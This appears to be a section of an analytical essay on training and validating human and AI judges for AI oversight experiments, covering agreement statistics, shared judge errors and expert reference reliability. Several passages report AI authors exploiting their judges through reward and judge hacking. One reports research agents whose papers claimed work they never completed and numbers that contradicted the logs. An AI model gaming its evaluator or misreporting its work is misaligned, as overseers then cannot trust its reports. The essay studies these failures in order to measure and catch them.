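Agreement statistics can't show whether a calibration discussion made grades more accurate. Suppose four non-specialists give a drug review a 7, and a pharmacologist who noticed that it misreports a trial gives it a 3, which is also the reference grade. The average grade is 3.2 points too high. If the group discusses the review and settles on 7, the raters agree perfectly, but the error rises to 4 points. If the pharmacologist instead explains the problem and everyone moves to 3, they also agree perfectly, and the error disappears.

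The first outcome is a danger when training aims at unanimity. *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, an article from the Rasch measurement community, compares such training to brainwashing and adds that judges never reach unanimity anyway. Hierarchy increases the danger because a junior judge may defer to a senior one without being persuaded. Once judges have settled on a joint grade, five of them provide little more evidence than one.

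Two precautions answer most of this objection. Judges should record a grade and their reasons before anyone speaks, so that the experimenter can see who changed their grade and whether an argument persuaded them. The experimenter should then test the judges individually on new works, comparing their grades with those of experts who took no part in the discussion. The judges will find more errors in reports that nobody has discussed if the pharmacologist taught them to check trials, but not if they only learned to go along with the group.

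*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) follows the first precaution while calibrating an AI judge. Two people with surgical knowledge graded 30 pieces of feedback independently, without seeing the AI's grades. They discussed only the cases where their grades differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. If both had independently given the same grade and the AI had given a different one, the case became an example in the AI's rubric. Those cases can't also serve as a test, since the rubric now contains the answers.

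Rater training may not need group discussion. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self‐Paced and Collaborative Frame‐of‐Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Raczynski and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 66 judges to train alone or in a group. All of them then graded 50 essays that experts had already graded, and the cheaper solo training appeared to be just as effective. Training alone keeps judges from pressuring one another, but it also means that a judge with specialist knowledge, such as a pharmacologist, can't teach the others.

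Neither precaution helps if the benchmark grade is wrong. A trainee who finds an error that the experts missed will fail the qualification test despite grading correctly. Judges in Palermo's programme could send a puzzling answer to their team leader with a note. An oversight experiment needs a similar process, with experts who are willing to change the benchmark.

### Training the reference experts

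Reference experts are the graders most like essay judges, because they understand the work and the experimenter wants them to apply one standard. Explained benchmarks, practice and independent grading should all suit them, but the usual amount of testing won't. At three hours per report, a 20-report qualification test would take an expert 60 hours. Hiding one pre-graded report among every 20, as Palermo's 5% implies, would check the expert only once per 60 hours of grading.

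Experts could practise on extracts instead, such as a methods section with its results. That would give them many decisions in an afternoon, although it wouldn't teach them to weigh one bad error against thirty sound pages. The rubric should also be specific to the task where possible. In Palermo's programme, answers graded with a general writing rubric produced slightly larger errors than those graded with a rubric written for the particular question. (Writing quality may simply be harder to grade than research skills, so the rubric may not be the whole explanation.)

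Judges described as trained can still agree poorly. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, eight trained judges graded work documents without knowing which condition produced them. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only .21 between the human judges, although their intraclass correlation was .56.

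Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast the career judges of large testing companies with the temporary annotators whom AI projects often hire. The 15 trained people who graded the news summaries gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time, but their weighted kappa was .50 for accuracy and .31 for coherence. Kappa tends to be low when most grades are the same, and most of these grades were near the top of the scale. Still, the experimenter should report how well the reference experts agreed before any discussion, not just that they attended a session.

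### Training as part of the protocol

When an experiment tests judges, it also tests their training. Suppose one arm practises using an AI critique, with feedback, while the other arm starts reading straight away. Any difference between them could come from the critique or from the practice. Both arms should receive the same grading instruction and the same amount of practice. While the critique arm learns to use the tool, the other arm should have a session of equal length.

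Even equal training changes the question. A judge who has studied ten flawed reports with an expert's explanation of each flaw is no longer the non-specialist who arrived that morning. "Unaided" now means unaided after a lesson in the kinds of error that the experiment contains. Suppose judges find these shares of the planted errors:

| | No critique | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 50% |
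| Training | 50% | 55% |

The critique adds 20 percentage points for untrained judges and 5 for trained ones. An experimenter who compared trained judges using the critique with untrained judges reading alone would report a 25-point difference and might credit all of it to the critique, although part of it came from training. With enough judges, the experimenter can test trained and untrained groups, each with and without the critique. With fewer judges, it makes sense to give everyone the training that judges would receive in practice and to describe that training in the results.

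Some training is still worthwhile because it can make the comparison more precise. With five judges per arm and the severity variance from the essay study, severity alone gave the difference between arms a standard error of 40 points. Halving that variance through training would reduce the standard error to about 28, the same as using ten untrained judges per arm. A session that explains the scale using reports on other subjects might achieve some of this reduction without teaching judges where the errors are.

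Qualification tests require more caution in an experiment than in an examination. Removing people who can't match the experts may remove the judges the experiment is meant to study. It can also bias the comparison if it happens after random assignment. For instance, if judges practise with the critique and it helps them pass, the critique arm will keep weaker judges whom the other arm would have lost. The experimenter can avoid this bias by testing everyone before assigning them, or by keeping everyone. Hidden pre-graded reports are harmless if the experimenter only records the results, but giving judges feedback on them during the experiment is extra training, and the two arms may not get equal amounts.

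### Prompts as training for AI judges

An AI judge that starts each grading with an empty context can learn a standard only from its prompt, unless developers retrain the model. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a grading prompt needs the same careful design and piloting as a rubric for human raters. The prompt can contain most of what a human rater would receive in training, including graded examples and a revised rubric.

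*Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a method modelled on human calibration sessions. An AI judge graded ten essays, explained each grade, saw the human grades and rewrote the rubric. It kept the new version only if agreement with human grades improved on a separate set of 100 essays. After ten rounds, the researchers tested the best rubric on essays not used in the process. They used one set of ASAP essays and TOEFL11, a collection of essays by learners of English.

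Agreement is measured here by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. One comparison started from three different rubrics:

| Starting rubric | ASAP, before and after | TOEFL11, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Official human rubric | .26 → .46 | .58 → .56 |
| Simplified human rubric | .33 → .41 | .59 → .58 |
| One sentence giving the scale | .17 → .48 | .57 → .64 |

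The one-sentence rubric ended up outperforming the official one on both collections, so a rubric that experts wrote for people isn't necessarily the best for an AI judge. Of the five models Harada and colleagues tried, though, the method improved four on ASAP but only two on TOEFL11.

The gains also don't show that the judges got better at telling essays apart. For two sets of grades with correlation *r*, means M and standard deviations S, and with J for the judge and E for the experts, quadratic weighted kappa is approximately

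κ = 2r·S_J·S_E / [S_J² + S_E² + (M_J − M_E)²]

If *r* is .6, both standard deviations are 1, and the judge is one standard deviation too severe, kappa is 1.2/3 = .40. A rubric that only made the judge more lenient could raise kappa to 1.2/2 = .60 without changing *r*, and so could adding a constant to the judge's scores. Reporting the correlation before and after the rubric change would show whether discrimination had also improved.

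Many of the additions to the refined rubrics were rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". Such rules help only if the judge can see X but weighs it wrongly, so a judge that can't recognise a misreported trial won't benefit from a rule that caps the grade of any report containing one. Extending the method to long AI work would also take a lot of expert time. It used 200 essays with human grades, and grading 200 reports at three hours each would take 600 hours.

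Raters might learn more from a report that gives written reasons than from one that gives only a number. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) has a model revise a rubric by comparing its own comments on a text with an expert's, which at least shows it what the expert objected to. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses 36 chatbot replies, each with grades and short explanations from five people. For each new reply, the system retrieves relevant examples and puts all five grades and explanations in the AI judge's prompt. These examples closely resemble benchmark works with explained grades, and they keep the human judges' disagreements visible. The researchers then compared the AI judge's grades with the average human grades on separate items. To find out how much the examples helped, an experimenter would also need to run the same judge without them.

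Correcting an AI judge through its prompt is less predictable than correcting a person. Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that reordering the examples can change a model's output. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners try to correct AI-generated scores by giving written feedback. One wanted a local change but the model rescored everything, while another expected a broad change that affected hardly any cases. The researchers' system, Attune, instead turns a user's corrections into fixed constraints on the scores.

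Chopra and colleagues also describe *criteria drift*, in which people discover what they want from a grader only as they look at its output. This is useful while an experimenter is still developing the rubric. If it continues during the experiment, early and late reports will be graded to different standards. The experimenter should therefore use practice reports to settle the rubric, the examples and their order, then freeze the whole prompt before testing the AI judge on reports it hasn't seen.

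## When judges agree but are wrong

Generalizability theory and the Rasch model mostly compare judges with one another. Both rely on the assumption that judges are interchangeable samples of competent opinion. If they are, their average defines the quality of a work, and a judge who departs from that average is in error. This is reasonable when trained teachers grade pupils' answers about rocks.

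In an oversight experiment, judges who share a blind spot make the same mistake, so averaging their scores doesn't remove it. If they lack the expertise to see a flaw, their average score may reflect how convincing a report is rather than how good it is. And if developers have trained the AI author to win the judges' approval, its reports will tend to contain whatever the judges wrongly reward.

### How a panel can share a mistake

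Suppose a judge's grade is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the report's real quality, a reaction to its polish that all the judges share, and the judge's individual error. Their variances are 1, 1 and 0.5. Any two judges will then correlate at 2/2.5 = .80, and the average of ten judges will have a generalizability coefficient of 2/2.05 = .98. But that average will correlate with real quality at only 1/√2.05 = .70, compared with .63 for a single judge. With unlimited judges, the correlation would still be only .71. We can't detect this problem from the grades alone, because the shared reaction to polish is part of the universe score.

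Shared errors are common among AI judges. If the errors of *n* judges correlate at ρ on average, the panel provides as much evidence as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies this idea to AI judges that choose between two answers, and estimates that a panel of ten provides as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agree. That implies a ρ of about .21, at which even an unlimited number of judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

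In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Both studies used short tasks, so the figures may differ for long reports. An experimenter can't calculate them from the panel's grades alone, because detecting a shared error requires comparing the grades with something outside the panel.

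### Flaws that the judges can't see

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites evidence that AI judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. Supplying the answer doesn't always help. In a Polish study that the review describes, an AI judge graded three AI-written judgments from an exam for the country's public-procurement appeals board. Given the official committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, it scored the judgments 85 to 90 out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are very few, but the failure is easy to understand, because an answer that contains nearly everything on a list of criteria may score high despite a fatal mistake.

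Experts can't see some flaws if they read only the finished work. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote one follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers, in directions proposed by scientists (nearly always the original authors). Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 cases the paper didn't match its own code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. The automated grader could detect these problems because it had the code and the logs. A panel of physicists with only the paper might agree that an experiment was well designed, without knowing that nobody had run it. To catch this, the panel would need the logs rather than more physicists.

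### Authors trained on the judge's approval

A judge whose errors average out over ordinary reports can still be badly wrong about reports chosen because that judge graded them highly. Suppose an AI author writes 100 drafts of equal quality, and the judge's grades scatter around that quality with a standard deviation of one point. If the author submits the draft with the highest grade, that grade will be about 2.5 points too high on average, even though nobody tried to deceive the judge. Training has a similar effect on a larger scale, because it reinforces whatever earned high grades, including qualities the judge overrates.

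Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as training continued, the score from the system that supplied the reward kept rising, while the score from a better standard eventually fell. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI authors trained with ordinary AI judges on tasks that have no checkable answer. Giving those judges rubrics written by the stronger reference judge did not solve the problem. AI authors trained with judges that reason before grading, however, earned very high scores from the reference judge. That is encouraging, but the reference judge was also an AI model, so the scores could reflect good work or a style that appeals to both judges.

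The resulting errors don't have to look strange. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), AI judges of school mathematics approved ordinary wrong solutions from models trained against them.

An experimenter who tests judges on one AI author's reports can't assume that the judges will stay as accurate after someone trains the author on their grades. Even if their accuracy falls, they may agree as much as before. If they share the weakness that training exploits, they could all approve the same bad report.

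### Separating the parts of a judge's error

The alternative to consensus is to compare each judge's grades with expert reference grades. In 1955, Lee Cronbach showed that a single measure of distance from such a reference mixes several kinds of error.

Let *d* be the judge's grade minus the experts' grade for one work on one criterion. The average of *d*² is the sum of four components, each of which is zero for a perfect judge.

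- *Elevation* is the square of the average *d*. It reflects overall leniency or severity.
- *Differential elevation* is the variance of the average error from work to work. It is large when a judge overrates some works and underrates others.
- *Stereotype accuracy* is the variance of the average error from criterion to criterion. The odd name comes from research on judging people, where it meant knowing what people are typically like.
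- *Differential accuracy* is the variance that remains. It reflects errors about particular works on particular criteria.

Suppose experts give a sound report 7 for accuracy and 7 for clarity, and a flawed report 3 and 7. A non-specialist gives 8 for everything. The errors are 1 and 1 for the sound report and 5 and 1 for the flawed one, so the mean squared error is 28/4 = 7. The average error is 2, which makes elevation 4, and each of the other three components is 1. If the judge had spotted the flaw but still scored everything one point too high, elevation would be 1 and the other components 0. Missing one flaw therefore raised all four components, including elevation, which looks like leniency. An experimenter shouldn't read elevation as pure severity unless the sound reports show the same offset.

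With only one overall grade per work, just elevation and differential elevation are left. They are enough to separate two very different judges.

| Grader | Four reports | Mean squared error | Elevation | Differential elevation | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2, 4, 6, 8 | | | | |
| Judge A | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Judge B | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | .45 |

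Both judges are off by two points on every report, so their mean absolute errors are also equal. Judge A is only lenient, so subtracting two points would correct every grade. Judge B is poor at distinguishing better reports from worse ones, and even the best straight-line correction leaves B's mean squared error at 4.

A protocol can reduce error without making judges better at telling good reports from bad ones. Suppose judges grade the same four reports, either unaided or with one of two AI critiques.

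| Protocol | Grades | Mean squared error | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 8 | .45 |
| Critique X | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 4 | .45 |
| Critique Y | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 1.00 |

Both critiques halve the mean squared error. Critique X only makes the judges two points harsher, which happens to cancel their leniency. A warning that AI reports often contain mistakes might do the same. Critique Y lets the judges rank the reports perfectly but makes them too harsh, which adding a constant to their scores could fix. An experimenter who reported only the mean squared error would call the critiques equally good.

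### Why low halo and leniency don't prove accuracy

Checking for halo, leniency and range restriction is a poor substitute for expert grades. In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a 1989 meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, Kevin Murphy and William Balzer correlated measures of those three effects with Cronbach's four measures of accuracy. The average correlation was .05, and they found no conditions under which the relationship was stronger.

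The classical measures often use only the judge's own ratings, so they can't distinguish a judge's bias from an accurate description of the works. High grades may mean that the works are good, and similar scores across criteria may be true halo. *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations* concludes that these "error" measures don't always measure inaccuracy, and that researchers need to take true halo into account. Conversely, a judge who picked every score at random from the whole scale would show no halo, leniency or range restriction, but the scores wouldn't indicate which works were good.

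Severity estimates are still useful. Severity measured against experts on the same works is Cronbach's elevation, which is a component of accuracy. But the meta-analysis gives reason not to treat clean rater-effect statistics as evidence that the judges are right.

### Stable AI judges that are still inaccurate

Repeated grading can make an AI judge look trustworthy because its scores are consistent, even if they are inaccurate. Sunkavalli's judges became highly consistent with one or two gradings per essay, and one model gave identical scores every time with the randomness in its answers turned off. Sunkavalli then tested accuracy on the English essays, using the root-mean-square difference between the two trained humans' scores as the benchmark.

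| Essay set | Best AI judge's error | Difference between the trained humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best AI judge matched the human benchmark on only one of four sets, even though the test favored the AI judges, since only the best of eleven had to match a single pair of humans. That set was also the one on which the humans' grades correlated least, at .62, so its benchmark was the easiest to beat, at least for ranking. Averaging more gradings from the same judge would not have closed the gap on the other sets, because the judge's consistent mistakes would remain.

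Good agreement on quality can also hide disagreement about which cases are hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. They fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to the human and AI grades. For each summary and criterion, they measured the average distance between the judges' grades and the model's predictions. A large distance meant the case was hard to judge.

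Estimates of summary quality from three experts and from the seven AI judges with at least 7 billion parameters correlated at .69, but their estimates of difficulty correlated at only .09. Across all the judges, AI models had more trouble with *consistency* (whether the article supports the summary), while humans had more trouble with coherence.

The .09 correlation probably understates the real overlap, because an average of three experts' deviations is a very noisy measure of difficulty and noise lowers correlations. The AI judges were also small open models, and the works were short. But if the result holds for long reports, an experimenter can't rely on disagreement among AI judges to pick the reports that need an expert. A case that every judge gets wrong in the same way would count as easy, because this measure captures how far judges depart from the panel's pattern, not from the truth.

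### How reliable are the experts?

All these accuracy tests rely on the reference being right. Under favourable conditions, experts can agree very closely. *Individual differences correlates of accuracy in evaluating others' performance effectiveness* describes 16 filmed performances, each five to nine minutes long, by people playing managers and recruiting interviewers. The researchers scripted each performance to show a chosen level of skill. *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors in the Judgment of Human Performance* reports that 14 experts then rated the tapes with a median intraclass correlation of .97. Their average ratings became the "true scores" for testing 146 students. Because the researchers had chosen the skill levels in advance, they could check the experts' ratings against those levels as well as against each other.

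Experts grading long written work usually agree much less. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was .58 for one professor's grades and .96 for the average of all 17. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by an average of 6.47 points.

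The grading method matters too. When practising attorneys compared AI-written answers in pairs, they recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely recovered it. The prompts were designed to produce answers at three levels of quality, so real answers may be harder to order. Still, the result shows that a specialist's numerical grades can poorly reflect what the specialist knows.

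Long AI research reports are also hard to judge. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five specialists to rank reports on computer science questions. Comparing three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Two specialists gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs of reports, with a tie counted as a separate verdict. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs where only one specialist declared a tie. That can't be right, because half credit for every remaining pair would raise agreement to only 77.5%. If the 82.9% figure actually gives those pairs full credit, the specialists chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

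Much of the disagreement seems to reflect different ideas of what makes a good report. One specialist's rankings followed their own judgments of relevance and coverage, while another specialist gave more weight to whether the sources supported the claims.

Hwang and colleagues also conclude that AI judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts. The AI's overall score agreed with 65.0% of near-experts' preferences and 57.3% of those from deep experts, who had written the questions. That gap could be due to chance, since there were only 60 and 75 pairs, and the questions also differed. A follow-up is more worrying for anyone building a reference, because near-experts who reviewed their disagreements with the AI about relevance switched to its answer more often than deep experts did. Experts grading for a reference should therefore record their grades before seeing an AI's.

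### What expert comparisons leave out

Lee and colleagues checked their automated grader by asking the scientists to criticise three AI-written papers each.

| What the scientist was asked | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Grader agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the stated goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Does it match the original in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

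For quality and impact, the grader both covered and agreed with only 48% of the criticisms. In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it motivated the new method. The grader had confidently rated the discussion as substantive because it included comparisons with earlier methods.

The perfect result for the stated goal is weaker evidence than it looks. The test starts from flaws that scientists found, so a grader that objected to everything would pass it. Only one scientist checked each paper, so that person's errors can't be told apart from the grader's. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also the best-performing agent in the benchmark. The scientists' check included none of its papers, so it couldn't show whether the grader favoured its own work.

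*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared experts, non-experts and automated graders. It used averaged expert grades as the reference for school essays and for 48 answers to specialised biology questions. Non-experts' grades differed from the reference by an average of 15.9% of the scale on the essays and 18.7% on the biology answers. Grades from GPT-4.1, an older model, differed by 13.4% and 12.0%.

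Only three non-experts graded each collection, so the result depends heavily on who they were. On the biology answers, the model's advantage was 5.3 percentage points in a simple comparison, but it fell to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for individual graders. Everyone also worked from rubrics, and each biology question had its own list of criteria. The rubrics therefore supplied much of the expertise that non-specialists lack when nobody knows in advance what might be wrong with a report. Because the study measured average absolute error, it doesn't show whether the model ranked answers better than the non-experts or merely matched the experts' severity.

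Dev and colleagues warn that human experts make mistakes, and that wrong reference grades may hide further improvements in the graders. The same holds for judges in oversight experiments.

### How an unreliable reference lowers accuracy

If the experts' errors are random and unrelated to the judge's, the judge's observed correlation with the reference equals its correlation with the experts' universe score multiplied by √*R*, where *R* is the reliability of the reference. This example uses the law professors' figures and a judge whose correlation with the universe score is .80.

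| Reference | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One professor | .58 | .61 |
| Average of three | .81 | .72 |
| Average of 17 | .96 | .78 |

The judge is the same in every row. Random expert error also adds its variance to the judge's mean squared error, so even a perfect judge would have an error above zero. Random expert error may partly explain why Sunkavalli's AI judges correlated weakly with the Portuguese reference scores. On the English essays, the best AI judges correlated at .51 to .69 with one trained human, while the other human correlated with that same person at .62 to .77.

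A judge can correlate more highly with each of two experts than the experts correlate with each other, so the experts' agreement is not a ceiling on the judge's accuracy. If two equally good experts correlate at .62, each correlates with their shared universe score at √.62 = .79. A judge who tracked that score perfectly would also correlate at .79 with either expert.

An experimenter can divide the observed correlation by √*R* to estimate what it would be with a perfectly reliable reference. This works only if the judge and the experts make independent errors. If they tend to make the same errors, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further. The same bias can affect a comparison of protocols. If the reference experts read the AI critique that one protocol uses, they may adopt its mistakes, and that protocol will look more accurate than it is.

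### Expert error or a different standard?

When two experts give a report 4 and 8, one of them may have missed something, or they may value different things. Averaging the grades to 6 treats both cases the same. Measured against that average, a judge who gives every report a 6 would seem perfectly accurate on this one, while a judge who shares one expert's standard would be two points off.

Experimenters need the experts' reasons to tell a factual mistake from a difference in standards. Suppose one expert gives a drug review a 4 and another gives it an 8. If the first says the review misreports a trial, the second can look up the trial and correct the 8 if the objection is right. But if both agree on the facts and one still considers missing dosing data a serious fault, more checking won't settle the disagreement.

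German examination law makes a similar distinction. Nagl explains that examiners may judge how persuasive an answer is but may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. AI judges may be bad at respecting such differences. In a study of Thai bar-exam essays, the grading rules left some questions open, and the three human examiners split. Of 26 AI judges, 22 graded in line with the majority's reading or close to it, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. Scoring those judges on agreement with the majority grade would have rewarded them for missing a legitimate view.

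Where experts still differ after checking the facts, the reference can keep their separate grades. The experimenter can then calculate a judge's accuracy against each set of grades across all the reports. A judge who closely matches one set has a coherent view of quality. A judge who matches neither may be missing flaws or applying a third standard, and only that judge's reasons will show which. Nagl cites evidence that forcing a single label on such cases can lead researchers to choose an AI judge that performs up to 31% worse.
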